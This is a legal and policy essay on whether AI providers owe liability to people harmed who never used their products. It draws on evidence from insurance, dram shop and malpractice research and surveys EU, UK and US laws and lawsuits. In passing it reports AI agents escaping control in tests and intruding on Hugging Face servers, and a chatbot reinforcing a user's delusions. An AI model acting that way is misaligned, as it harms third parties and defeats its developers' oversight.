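Car accidents are a fairly good analogy for harm to non-users, because people in the other car never made an agreement with the driver. Starting in 1971, more than a dozen American states adopted no-fault insurance. Under that system, injured people collect from their own insurer and can sue the other driver only if their injuries or costs pass a threshold.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied every US state from 1970 to 1998. Because most no-fault states had made insurance compulsory at the same time, they compared these states with those that only had compulsory insurance. They also controlled for lasting differences between states and nationwide changes from year to year. They estimated that no-fault laws raised traffic deaths by about 6 per cent, which across the country would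 be 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year. Deaths also rose with the threshold for suing.

The estimate was smaller when limited to the four-year window around each change, and it could then have been due to chance. Other researchers have found more deaths after no-fault took effect, fewer deaths, or no difference. The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom wrote in Jotwell in 2015 that nearly a dozen attempts to measure the effect had produced mixed evidence.

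The 6 per cent figure, if right, is notable because careless drivers also risk their own lives, which gives them a strong reason to be careful whatever the law says. People at an AI company are unlikely to die because its chatbot encouraged someone to attack a stranger, so liability might matter more there. But a company, unlike an ordinary driver, has a public reputation to protect.

Cohen and Dehejia also studied compulsory insurance, which reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points from an average of 12.9 per cent. They estimated that each one-point fall raised traffic deaths by about 2 per cent, presumably because newly insured drivers had less to lose. This result is less secure because it assumes that the laws affected deaths mainly by making people buy insurance, and when Cohen and Dehejia compared deaths directly, they found no clear change after the laws. *On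 the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, also found more traffic deaths where states raised the minimum cover. Shavell saw the same drawback in compulsory insurance, that insured people have less reason to take care. It would probably apply to AI companies too unless insurers inspected their models and charged more for risky ones.

An AI provider is more like a bar that serves a drunk driver than like the driver. The bar supplies the product, the customer misuses it, and the victim has no contract with either of them. Under dram shop laws, people injured by a drunk customer can sue the bar that served him if he was underage, or if the server knew or should have known he was already drunk.

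The best summary is a 2011 review by Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues, *Effects of Dram Shop Liability and Enhanced Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives*. Six of its 11 studies measured deaths in alcohol-related crashes. Where bars were liable for harm caused by drunk customers, the median reduction in these deaths was 6.4 per cent, with estimates ranging from 3.7 to 11.3 per cent. Two studies of all traffic deaths found a median reduction of 4.8 per cent.

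Another study in the review followed two lawsuits that bereaved families brought against Texas bars in 1983 and 1984. Newspapers and the drinks trade press covered both. Single-vehicle crashes at night, which often involve alcohol, fell by 6.6 per cent after the first suit and by a further 5.3 per cent after the second, compared with the 47 other mainland states. The true effects could have been anywhere from under 1 to about 11 per cent. If the suits caused the fall, they must have influenced many bars that nobody had sued.

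Rammohan and colleagues considered the evidence strong, but the studies they reviewed overlap in years and states, so they are not fully independent. Most also predate the late 1990s, when several states capped what bars could owe and made cases harder to prove. Nobody had measured whether the benefits exceeded the legal costs. The evidence for having the police enforce the ban on serving drunk customers was weaker, with only two studies and conflicting results.

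The dram shop studies suggest that courts can change a supplier's behaviour by holding it liable for harm its customers do to strangers. They are more relevant to whether AI providers should owe non-users a duty than to contract clauses, because bars don't ask drinkers to sign indemnities. A bartender can also see that a customer is drunk, while a provider has to pick out a few dangerous people among hundreds of millions of users. The comparison is strongest when the company's staff have already noticed the danger, as OpenAI's reviewers did with the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

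### Caps on damages

Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped what malpractice victims could recover for noneconomic losses. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that caps like these were associated with more preventable injuries in hospitals.

*The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) describes the method from a 2020 draft. Zabinski and Black compared the five states with 26 others, using hospital discharge records from 1999 to 2010. They combined 22 measures of avoidable harm because each kind of mistake is too rare to show a clear pattern alone. Injuries rose by 16 per cent relative to the other states, while malpractice payouts per physician fell by 31 per cent.

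Engstrom, who reviewed an earlier draft, found this surprising because doctors are well protected from the cost of their mistakes. Only about 2 per cent of negligently injured patients sue, and one in six valid claims goes unpaid, so fewer than two in 100 of these patients receive any payment. Insurers pay most of that money and rarely raise a doctor's premiums after a lawsuit. If doctors cared only about expected costs, a cap on damages should hardly affect them. Doctors may respond more to the fear of being sued than to the expense, or hospitals may spend less on safety when they expect smaller claims. An AI company with little insurance is more exposed to these costs, so a cap might affect it more.

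Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, used a grant from a hospital association to review more than 100 pieces of evidence. They concluded that caps on noneconomic damages generally reduce malpractice risk and the use of services without making patients worse off. They count Zabinski and Black's result among the exceptions, and note that the same study found no increase in deaths.

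A 2020 review by Michelle Mello and colleagues also found that most of 37 studies showed no statistically significant link between liability and better care. Needleman replies that small studies can miss a real effect, and that in all but one of the studies of legal reform, the estimates pointed towards worse care when liability fell. Courtemanche and Garuccio accept the general point that a null result may only mean the estimate was imprecise. It seems plausible that caps cause some additional non-fatal mistakes, but that conclusion rests heavily on one study.

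Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, reached nearly the opposite result for a wider range of accidents. They studied non-traffic accidental deaths from 1981 to 2000, including falls, poisonings, drownings and fires, and estimated that states' tort reforms were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths in total. The table shows their estimates for each reform, and the results when they allowed each state's death rate to follow its own trend.

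| Reform | Change in accidental deaths | Change after allowing for state trends |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on noneconomic damages | −3.5% | −2.2% |
| Stricter proof for punitive damages | −2.6% | +0.9% |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | +0.1% |
| Limits on interest before judgment | −4.9% | −1.7% |
| Deducting the victim's insurance payments from damages | +4.7% | +3.6% |
| Letting juries hear about those payments | +2.4% | −1.2% |

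Most of the apparent benefit disappears in the last column. The only estimate there that is statistically significant by the usual test is the increase in deaths when courts deduct the victim's own insurance from what the injurer owes. The reduction from caps is borderline. Allowing for state trends can hide a gradual effect as well as remove a false one, so the last column isn't necessarily right, but it makes the figure of 24,000 much less certain. Rubin and Shepherd suggest that deducting insurance may be more harmful because it can leave the injurer paying nothing. A ruling that AI providers owe no duty to non-users would also leave the injurer paying nothing.

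Both sets of results could still be right. Zabinski and Black counted mostly non-fatal injuries to people already in hospital, while Rubin and Shepherd counted deaths, few of which resulted from medical care. Rubin and Shepherd think lower liability can save lives by making medicines, safety equipment and doctors cheaper or easier to find. Courtemanche and Garuccio found that caps on noneconomic damages increase the supply of doctors in some places. A county could therefore gain an emergency doctor who saves people after falls, while its hospital becomes slightly more careless with inpatients.

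Lower prices mainly benefit customers. If a ChatGPT user assaults a neighbour, the neighbour gains nothing from the user's cheaper subscription. Outsiders could benefit if the cheaper product replaced something more dangerous, as a driver-assistance system would if it hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. Rubin and Shepherd's theory gives much less reason to reduce liability when a product only adds a new danger for strangers.

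### Implants and frightened suppliers

The most direct evidence that liability can go too far comes from medical implants. Large chemical companies such as DuPont supplied plastics to implant makers, usually with a warning that testing the finished device was not the supplier's responsibility. DuPont's customers included Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, whose products turned out to have widespread problems. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and despite the warning, patients sued DuPont because it could pay.

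Suppliers then withdrew from implants, including kinds that had caused no lawsuits. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had problems of their own. Implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could buy plastics from foreign suppliers more easily. The chemical companies' own patenting did not fall noticeably, because implants were a small part of their business.

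In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protected suppliers from these lawsuits if they had not helped design or make the implant. Implant patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later, though Galasso and Luo present this as an illustration, not a precise estimate, of the law's effect. They put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the injuries those devices might have caused.

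Galasso and Luo suggest that AI could have the same problem, because a few large suppliers sell to many small firms that may go bankrupt. In the clinic example, where a chatbot gave bad advice about a boy's fever, OpenAI was left with most of the bill because the software firm had little money. If medical chatbots brought in 1 per cent of a provider's revenue but caused most of its lawsuits, the provider might forbid medical uses, since it would lose little income by doing so.

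But DuPont did not design the jaw implant, whereas an AI provider's model writes the advice that injures the patient. A law copied from the 1998 Act might protect a company that rents computers to the provider, but not the provider itself. Liability also doesn't always reduce innovation. Galasso and Luo cite a 1993 study in which Viscusi and Moore found that American firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, perhaps partly to make their products safer. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo's later study of lawsuits over medical devices, found that companies introduced fewer new products in the categories involved but did not patent less.

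### What AI providers changed after lawsuits

AI companies have announced new precautions soon after lawsuits and scandals, but the lawsuits were rarely the only pressure on them. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over his suicide. The same day, the company published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). On 2 September OpenAI promised parental controls within a month (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025), and it launched them on 29 September (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death*, 2025).

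Five weeks is quick, so the lawsuit probably affected the timing. But OpenAI wrote that the work was already under way and that it had begun building family features earlier in the year. The day before the Raines sued, 44 state attorneys general had written to AI companies about harm to children. *OpenAI, Meta Vow to Fix AI Chatbots for Distressed Teens* reports that at about the same time Meta, which the Raines had not sued, announced limits on what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers.

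The suit also made the news, and OpenAI may have feared the publicity more than the damages. The complaint makes a more suggestive allegation, that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. If that is true, the company took more care where wealthy copyright owners were already suing AI developers. But a request for a song's lyrics may also be easier to recognise than a suicidal teenager.

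Parental controls mostly protect users, but they can also help non-users in a user's family. Parents receive a notice when the system detects that their child is in acute distress.

The changes after the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the Grok scandal came before the victims' best-known lawsuits.

| Company's announcement | Date | Lawsuit | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promises parental controls | 2 September 2025 | The Raines sued a week earlier | Attorneys general, press reports |
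| X stops Grok editing photographs of real people into revealing clothes | 14 January 2026 | Ashley St. Clair sued a day later | Investigations in Britain and California, blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia |
| OpenAI tells Canada's government that it has loosened its criteria for calling the police | Late February 2026 | The first family sued in March | Press reports, a summons from Canadian ministers |

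Regulators seem the most likely cause of X's change. Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation two days earlier, and it can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, far more than one victim would normally win. In Canada, ministers had called OpenAI in after newspapers reported that its staff had discussed the shooter's account months before the attack. OpenAI then wrote that it would have reported the account to the police under its new criteria. But its fuller public statement on community safety, in April, came after the first lawsuits.

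Liability may still have had an influence. Both companies could foresee lawsuits, and a company that expects to be sued has a reason to act before a suit is filed. The order of events is therefore weak evidence for or against that influence.

The announcements also describe precautions without giving their results. In *An update on our mental health-related work*, OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" with its parental controls. This suggests that parents use the controls, but it doesn't show whether fewer teenagers have come to harm.

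### What would a convincing test look like?

A good test would compare one state with others for several years before and after it changed what AI providers owe non-users, as Cohen and Dehejia did with no-fault laws. For example, a state's supreme court might hold that a provider must act on a credible threat once its staff have reviewed it, while other states recognised no such duty.

The main difficulty in comparing states is that providers usually offer the same model everywhere. If a ruling in California led OpenAI to change ChatGPT nationwide, users in Texas would get the change too, and comparing the two states would show no effect even if the ruling had worked. Rubin and Shepherd note a similar problem with medicines, whose prices are set nationally. Researchers would do better to study precautions that can differ by place, such as reports to local police or features that a company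 turns off in some states.

Counting serious injuries probably wouldn't work, because there are too few of them. Reliably detecting a 6 per cent fall, roughly the size of the dram shop effect, would take more than 4,000 incidents before the change and about as many after it, even if nothing else changed. A new right to sue would also encourage more victims to come forward, so recorded harm could rise while actual harm fell. It would be better to measure how models respond to a fixed set of requests, such as requests for threats against a named person or to undress somebody in a photograph. Independent testers could send the same requests from accounts in every state each month, and combine the results as Zabinski and Black combined their 22 kinds of hospital injury.

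States also tend to change several laws at once, and different states do so in different years. Courtemanche and Garuccio warn that older methods can give misleading results when places adopt a law at different times and its effects vary. Researchers would need newer methods that account for this, and they should choose their measures before seeing the results.

Testing the contract terms themselves would require a different comparison. On 31 May 2025, OpenAI widened the indemnity that its business customers give it. Testers who had been sending the same requests to several providers since 2024 could have checked whether OpenAI's models then became less careful than its competitors'. One change at one company would be weak evidence, because OpenAI also released new models that year. A court ruling that stopped every provider from enforcing such indemnities in one state would be more useful,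 if providers then treated customers there differently.

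## Which laws override these clauses or protect non-users directly?

Few laws deal directly with the clauses in AI providers' contracts, and the most important one is only now taking effect. By 9 December 2026, European Union countries must stop companies from using contracts to limit their liability to people injured by defective products, and the definition of a product now expressly includes software. Britain has similar rules for physical goods. The United States has no general statute of this kind, so Americans rely mostly on court-made rules such as those in section 18 of the *Restatement*. Providers' terms seldom bind non-users, who therefore usually gain more from laws that give them new claims or make existing ones easier to prove.

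### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to pass laws making manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It replaces a 1985 directive, and its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law may limit or exclude a company's liability to the injured person, so a European user with a valid claim could ignore a $100 liability cap. Article 15 doesn't stop businesses from dividing the cost among themselves, so a software firm that had promised to indemnify its AI provider might still have to do so.

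Individuals who suffer damage can claim under the directive even if they never bought or used the product, and so can their heirs, but companies can't. The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. A defamed councillor would have no claim under the directive unless the accusation made her ill.

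The rules of proof may help non-users more than Article 15 does. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian in Munich. She has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. If she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a video of the robot failing to brake, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs. The court presumes that the robot was defective if the company fails to disclose this evidence, if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once she establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused any injury typical of that defect. If the technology is still too complex for her to prove her case, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut each presumption.

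Under Article 13, a manufacturer still owes the full amount when someone else helped cause the harm. A chatbot company partly to blame for an assault by a user would owe the victim her full loss, including the non-economic damages that California divides by fault, and could try to recover a share from the user. The victim would first have to show that the chatbot was defective, and a court might still decide that the user's crime was the real cause.

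It is also uncertain whether bad advice makes a chatbot defective. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a reader who suffered a toxic reaction after following an Austrian newspaper column, which mistakenly said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product. A provider can argue that a chatbot's reply is information, and a claimant can answer that the product is the software that produced it. The mushroom encyclopaedia case raises much the same question for American courts.

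The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, still governs older products, so lawyers will probably argue about when a frequently updated chatbot became a new product. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law to adopt the new rules in September 2025. If a country misses the deadline for adopting them, a victim generally can't enforce the new directive against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it where they can. The victim may also be able to claim compensation from the state.

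The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made fault easier to prove in cases outside the product rules. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. European law on defamation and data protection remains more useful to the councillor than the new product liability directive.

### Britain's two statutes

Britain kept the law it had passed to carry out the 1985 directive. Under section 7 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a company can't use a contract term, notice or any other provision to limit its liability for a defective product to the injured person or their dependants or relatives. But the Act defines products as goods and electricity, and it isn't clear whether this includes software delivered online. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began reviewing the Act in 2025, partly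 because of AI.

The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 applies to negligence, so the claimant doesn't need to show that a product was involved. Under section 2, a business can't exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and it can exclude liability for other losses only if that is reasonable. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 now contains similar rules for consumers. Both statutes apply to notices as well as contract terms, so a provider can't avoid them by posting a disclaimer on its website and arguing that strangers had notice of it. But neither statute creates a duty of care, so a non-user still has to establish one.

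### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Congress on 29 September 2025. Section 201 would bar AI developers from including terms that waive a right, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm that the bill covers. The ban would apply to consumer terms and to contracts with "deployers", and courts could not enforce terms that broke it.

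OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to defend a $100 cap on a death claim as reasonable. Section 201's effect on arbitration clauses is less certain. Congress, unlike the states, can override the Federal Arbitration Act, but the U.S. Supreme Court expects it to do so clearly. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the court enforced an arbitration clause even though the statute gave consumers a "right to sue" that they could not waive. Section 201 is more specific than that statute, but it doesn't mention arbitration by name.

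Section 101 would help non-users more. It would make a developer strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous AI system, even to claimants who had no contract with the developer. The danger could arise from foreseeable misuse, which would help the assaulted neighbour, and the bill counts financial and reputational injury as harm. But only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general could sue, so a company whose servers an AI agent had damaged apparently could not, although the headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer".

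The bill would also move some costs from business customers to developers, the reverse of what the providers' contracts do. If the developer is insolvent or the court can't reach it, the business that deployed the system may have to pay the victim, but it can then seek reimbursement from the developer, including its legal costs. That right is worth little against an insolvent developer, but it could matter against a foreign one. The bill doesn't expressly ban the indemnities that business customers now give providers.

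The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day the senators introduced it, and in June 2026 BillTrack50 still listed that as the last action. A much longer AI bill from Senator Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has sections with the same titles. ISACo's *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (2026) summarises a 2026 Illinois bill that would prevent a chatbot's owner from disclaiming liability when harmful information leads to bodily harm to a user or "any third party". The Illinois bill might not stop a company from using its warnings as evidence, as OpenAI did against Walters.

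### Liability for what the model does

In 2025 Rhode Island legislators considered a bill written specifically for non-users. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) is the House version of the Senate bill S 358. It would make a developer pay for a non-user's injury however careful the developer had been, on these conditions:

1. The model cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, or somebody derived it from such a model.
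2. The model caused the injury by doing something that would be negligent, a deliberate tort or a crime if a sane adult did it.
3. The user, and any company that had modified the model, neither intended that conduct nor could reasonably have anticipated it.

The Rhode Island bill would hold the model to the standard of a person and make the developer answer for it, much as an employer is liable for its staff. A courier firm pays when its driver carelessly hits a cyclist, however well it trained him. If a tort requires intent or knowledge, the court would presume that the model had the same state of mind as a person who acted that way, unless the developer persuaded the court otherwise. This presumption would remove one difficulty in suing over a computer intrusion by AI agents.

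The developer could defend itself by showing either that the model had met the standard of care for people who do the same job, or that it had merely failed at its task in a way that would not be a tort or a crime for a person. The bill excludes defamation entirely.

The bill's sponsors wanted to cover cases where nobody meant the harm and the user was not careless. In those cases, the victim has no claim against the user and will struggle to prove the developer negligent, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025). Gabriel Weil, who favours liability as the main tool of AI governance, called the bill "balanced" and "innovation-friendly".

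The third condition excludes most cases in which a user attacks someone with a chatbot's help, since the user wanted the help. Adams's estate might have an argument under such a law, because her son presumably did not ask ChatGPT to worsen his delusions. OpenAI could reply that he should have expected it to agree with him.

A committee held S 358 for further study on 18 March 2025, according to BillTrack50. The 2026 version, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026), drops the computing threshold and covers users as well as non-users. It also makes the two defences absolute against any liability, including under ordinary tort law. This could leave some non-users worse off than under present law. Suppose a delivery robot reacts as quickly as a careful human courier would but still hits a pedestrian, and its developer had left out a cheap sensor that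 would have prevented the accident. Today the pedestrian might win by proving that the design was defective, but under the 2026 bill the developer would have a complete defence.

TechNet (2026), a technology industry association, opposed the bill for other reasons. It argued that there is no settled human standard of care for a model that does many different jobs, and that developers of freely available models would be liable for uses they can't control. Both are serious objections. Its argument that liability regardless of care removes the incentive to invest in safety is weak, because a company that pays for every accident saves money whenever it prevents one. A committee held this bill for further study too, on 26 March 2026, according to BillTrack50.

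California's AB 316 bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can argue that others were at fault. The governor signed the law in October 2025 (Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Baker Botts).

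AB 316 therefore removes a defense but does not create a new right to sue. It would matter most if a provider's own agents damaged someone's servers, since the provider could not simply blame the agents. The provider could still argue that it had no reason to foresee what they did. The law would matter less in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where OpenAI's main arguments concern duty and free speech.

The table shows how the directive and the two main American proposals would apply to different kinds of victims. Neither American proposal is law.

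| Non-user | EU directive | AI LEAD Act | Rhode Island bill of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour whom a user assaults | Yes, if the chatbot was defective and caused the injury | Yes, if the misuse was foreseeable and the chatbot unreasonably dangerous | Usually no, because the user wanted the help |
| Councillor whom a chatbot defames | Only for medically recognised harm | Possibly; reputational injury counts | No |
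| Colleague in a fake nude | Only for medically recognised harm | Possibly; some emotional distress counts | No, because the user intended it |
| Family that loses a flat | No | Possibly; financial injury counts | Probably not, because the loss is financial |
| Pedestrian hit by a robot | Yes, if the robot was defective | Yes, if the robot was unreasonably dangerous | Yes, if a large enough model drove it carelessly |
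| Company whose servers AI agents damage | No | Apparently not | Possibly, unless the provider could have anticipated the damage |

The last entry is odd because a provider that runs its own agents is also their user, so it would escape this form of strict liability if it could have anticipated what they did. The harmed company would then have to sue for negligence, where the provider's ability to anticipate those actions would help the company's case.

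### Illinois's proposed shield

An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would have protected developers instead of non-users. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February 2026. It covered "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by an AI without meaningful human involvement that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer would not be liable if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model. The wording doesn't clearly require the developer to keep following the protocol after release.

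A developer that had written a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the EU's safety requirements for AI models or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. Developers would not have to meet the publication requirements for a new model that they did not expect to differ materially from one they had already evaluated.

Most of the non-users discussed so far would have kept their claims, because few AI incidents come close to 100 victims. But the threshold has the strange result that a developer can owe less when more people are hurt. Suppose an AI agent disables a factory's safety system without human involvement, in a way that would be criminal for a person, and seriously injures 99 people whose losses are $5 million each. The developer could owe $495 million. If the agent seriously injured one more person, a developer that met the conditions would owe nothing.

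Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI argued the Illinois bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, who supports a narrow duty to warn, noted that the law usually holds companies liable for very dangerous activities whatever their state of mind, and that intent would be extremely hard to prove. Weil objected that developers would get nearly complete protection in return for very little.

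A better argument for some protection from liability is that a company couldn't pay for the largest disasters anyway. Congress partly accepted that reasoning in 1957, when it limited what nuclear reactor operators could owe. But it also required them to arrange money for victims, and their insurance and shared fund now total roughly $16 billion. SB 3444 had no such fund, so the victims would have borne the losses themselves.

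OpenAI dropped its support for the shield in May. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the "liability safe harbor" and had backed the bill for other reasons, according to Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). On 22 May the bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois passed a different bill, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported. From January 2027 it will require independent safety audits and reports of serious incidents (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Audit reports could give victims evidence but would not give them a legal claim.

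### Federal preemption

Congress could override state law on any of these issues, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state laws about AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 that July. The House text would have exempted general laws that treat AI like comparable technology, so a victim could probably still have sued for ordinary negligence. However, AB 316 and a law like Rhode Island's could have been blocked.

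In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't itself abolish a state's tort claims. The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 could matter more to non-users, because they would stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful conduct with their models. If Congress applied that to private damages as well as fines, the assaulted neighbour could lose her claim against the provider. She would still have a claim against her attacker, who may not be able to pay.

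Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced another federal proposal, the RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect developers who publish certain information about their models from many claims over mistakes made when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products. These professionals' patients and clients are often non-users. A patient could still sue her doctor, but if the doctor had used the tool carefully and the error came from the model, she might have nobody to sue successfully.

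### Lawsuits by states

An attorney general who sues a provider is not a party to its terms, so a user's arbitration clause doesn't force the case into arbitration. In *EEOC v. Waffle House*, the U.S. Supreme Court let a federal agency seek money in court for a worker who had agreed to arbitrate. A California appeal court followed this reasoning in 2023 and let state officials pursue claims for Uber and Lyft drivers who had agreed to arbitration. A state's lawsuit can therefore be particularly useful to users who gave up their right to go to court. Non-users have seldom given up that right, but they need to know whether they would receive any of the money the state recovers.

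| Lawsuit against OpenAI | Money sought | Would a non-user receive any? |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026 | Damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation | Possibly, but the state doesn't specifically request payments to individual victims |
| Eight states, October 2026 | Fines of up to $50,000 per violation | Not from the fines |
| California, November 2026 | $2,500 per violation from each defendant, restitution and profits | Probably not |

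Florida's case comes closest to a non-user's own claim. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of helping mass shooters, among many other things. Besides unfair trade practices, it alleges negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. It argues that ChatGPT is a product and that OpenAI must warn of dangers even from unintended uses. The state seeks damages for harm to Florida and its citizens but doesn't explain how the money would be shared.

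The eight states' lawsuits mainly claim that OpenAI misled the public about safety. Some of the alleged harm fell on non-users, since the states allege that ChatGPT helped users plan violent attacks (Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa has a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states also want OpenAI to delete user data and limit its tests of advanced models (Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026)). Limits on testing might protect non-users from future accidents.

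California sued OpenAI over the intrusion at Hugging Face, alleging that the company admitted losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during tests but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Restitution under California's Unfair Competition Law returns money or property that a company obtained improperly, so subscribers might get some of their fees back, but a non-user who never paid OpenAI would have little to reclaim.

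California also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, and a court can order a company to pay for removing one. In 2017, a California appeal court upheld an order requiring former lead paint makers to pay for cleaning up older homes, whose occupants had no contract with them. The companies later settled for $305 million. Such an order might make OpenAI pay for better safeguards, but it would not compensate people for past injuries. Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids in 2021, partly because it did not want to apply the doctrine to the sale of lawful products.

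A state's victory could still help a non-user with her own case. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court let shareholders rely on findings that a federal regulator had already obtained against the same company, so they did not have to prove those facts themselves. If a Florida jury found ChatGPT defectively designed, a victim might be able to use that finding against OpenAI. If the state settled, as states often do, she would have no finding to use. Documents that became public during the lawsuit might still help her.
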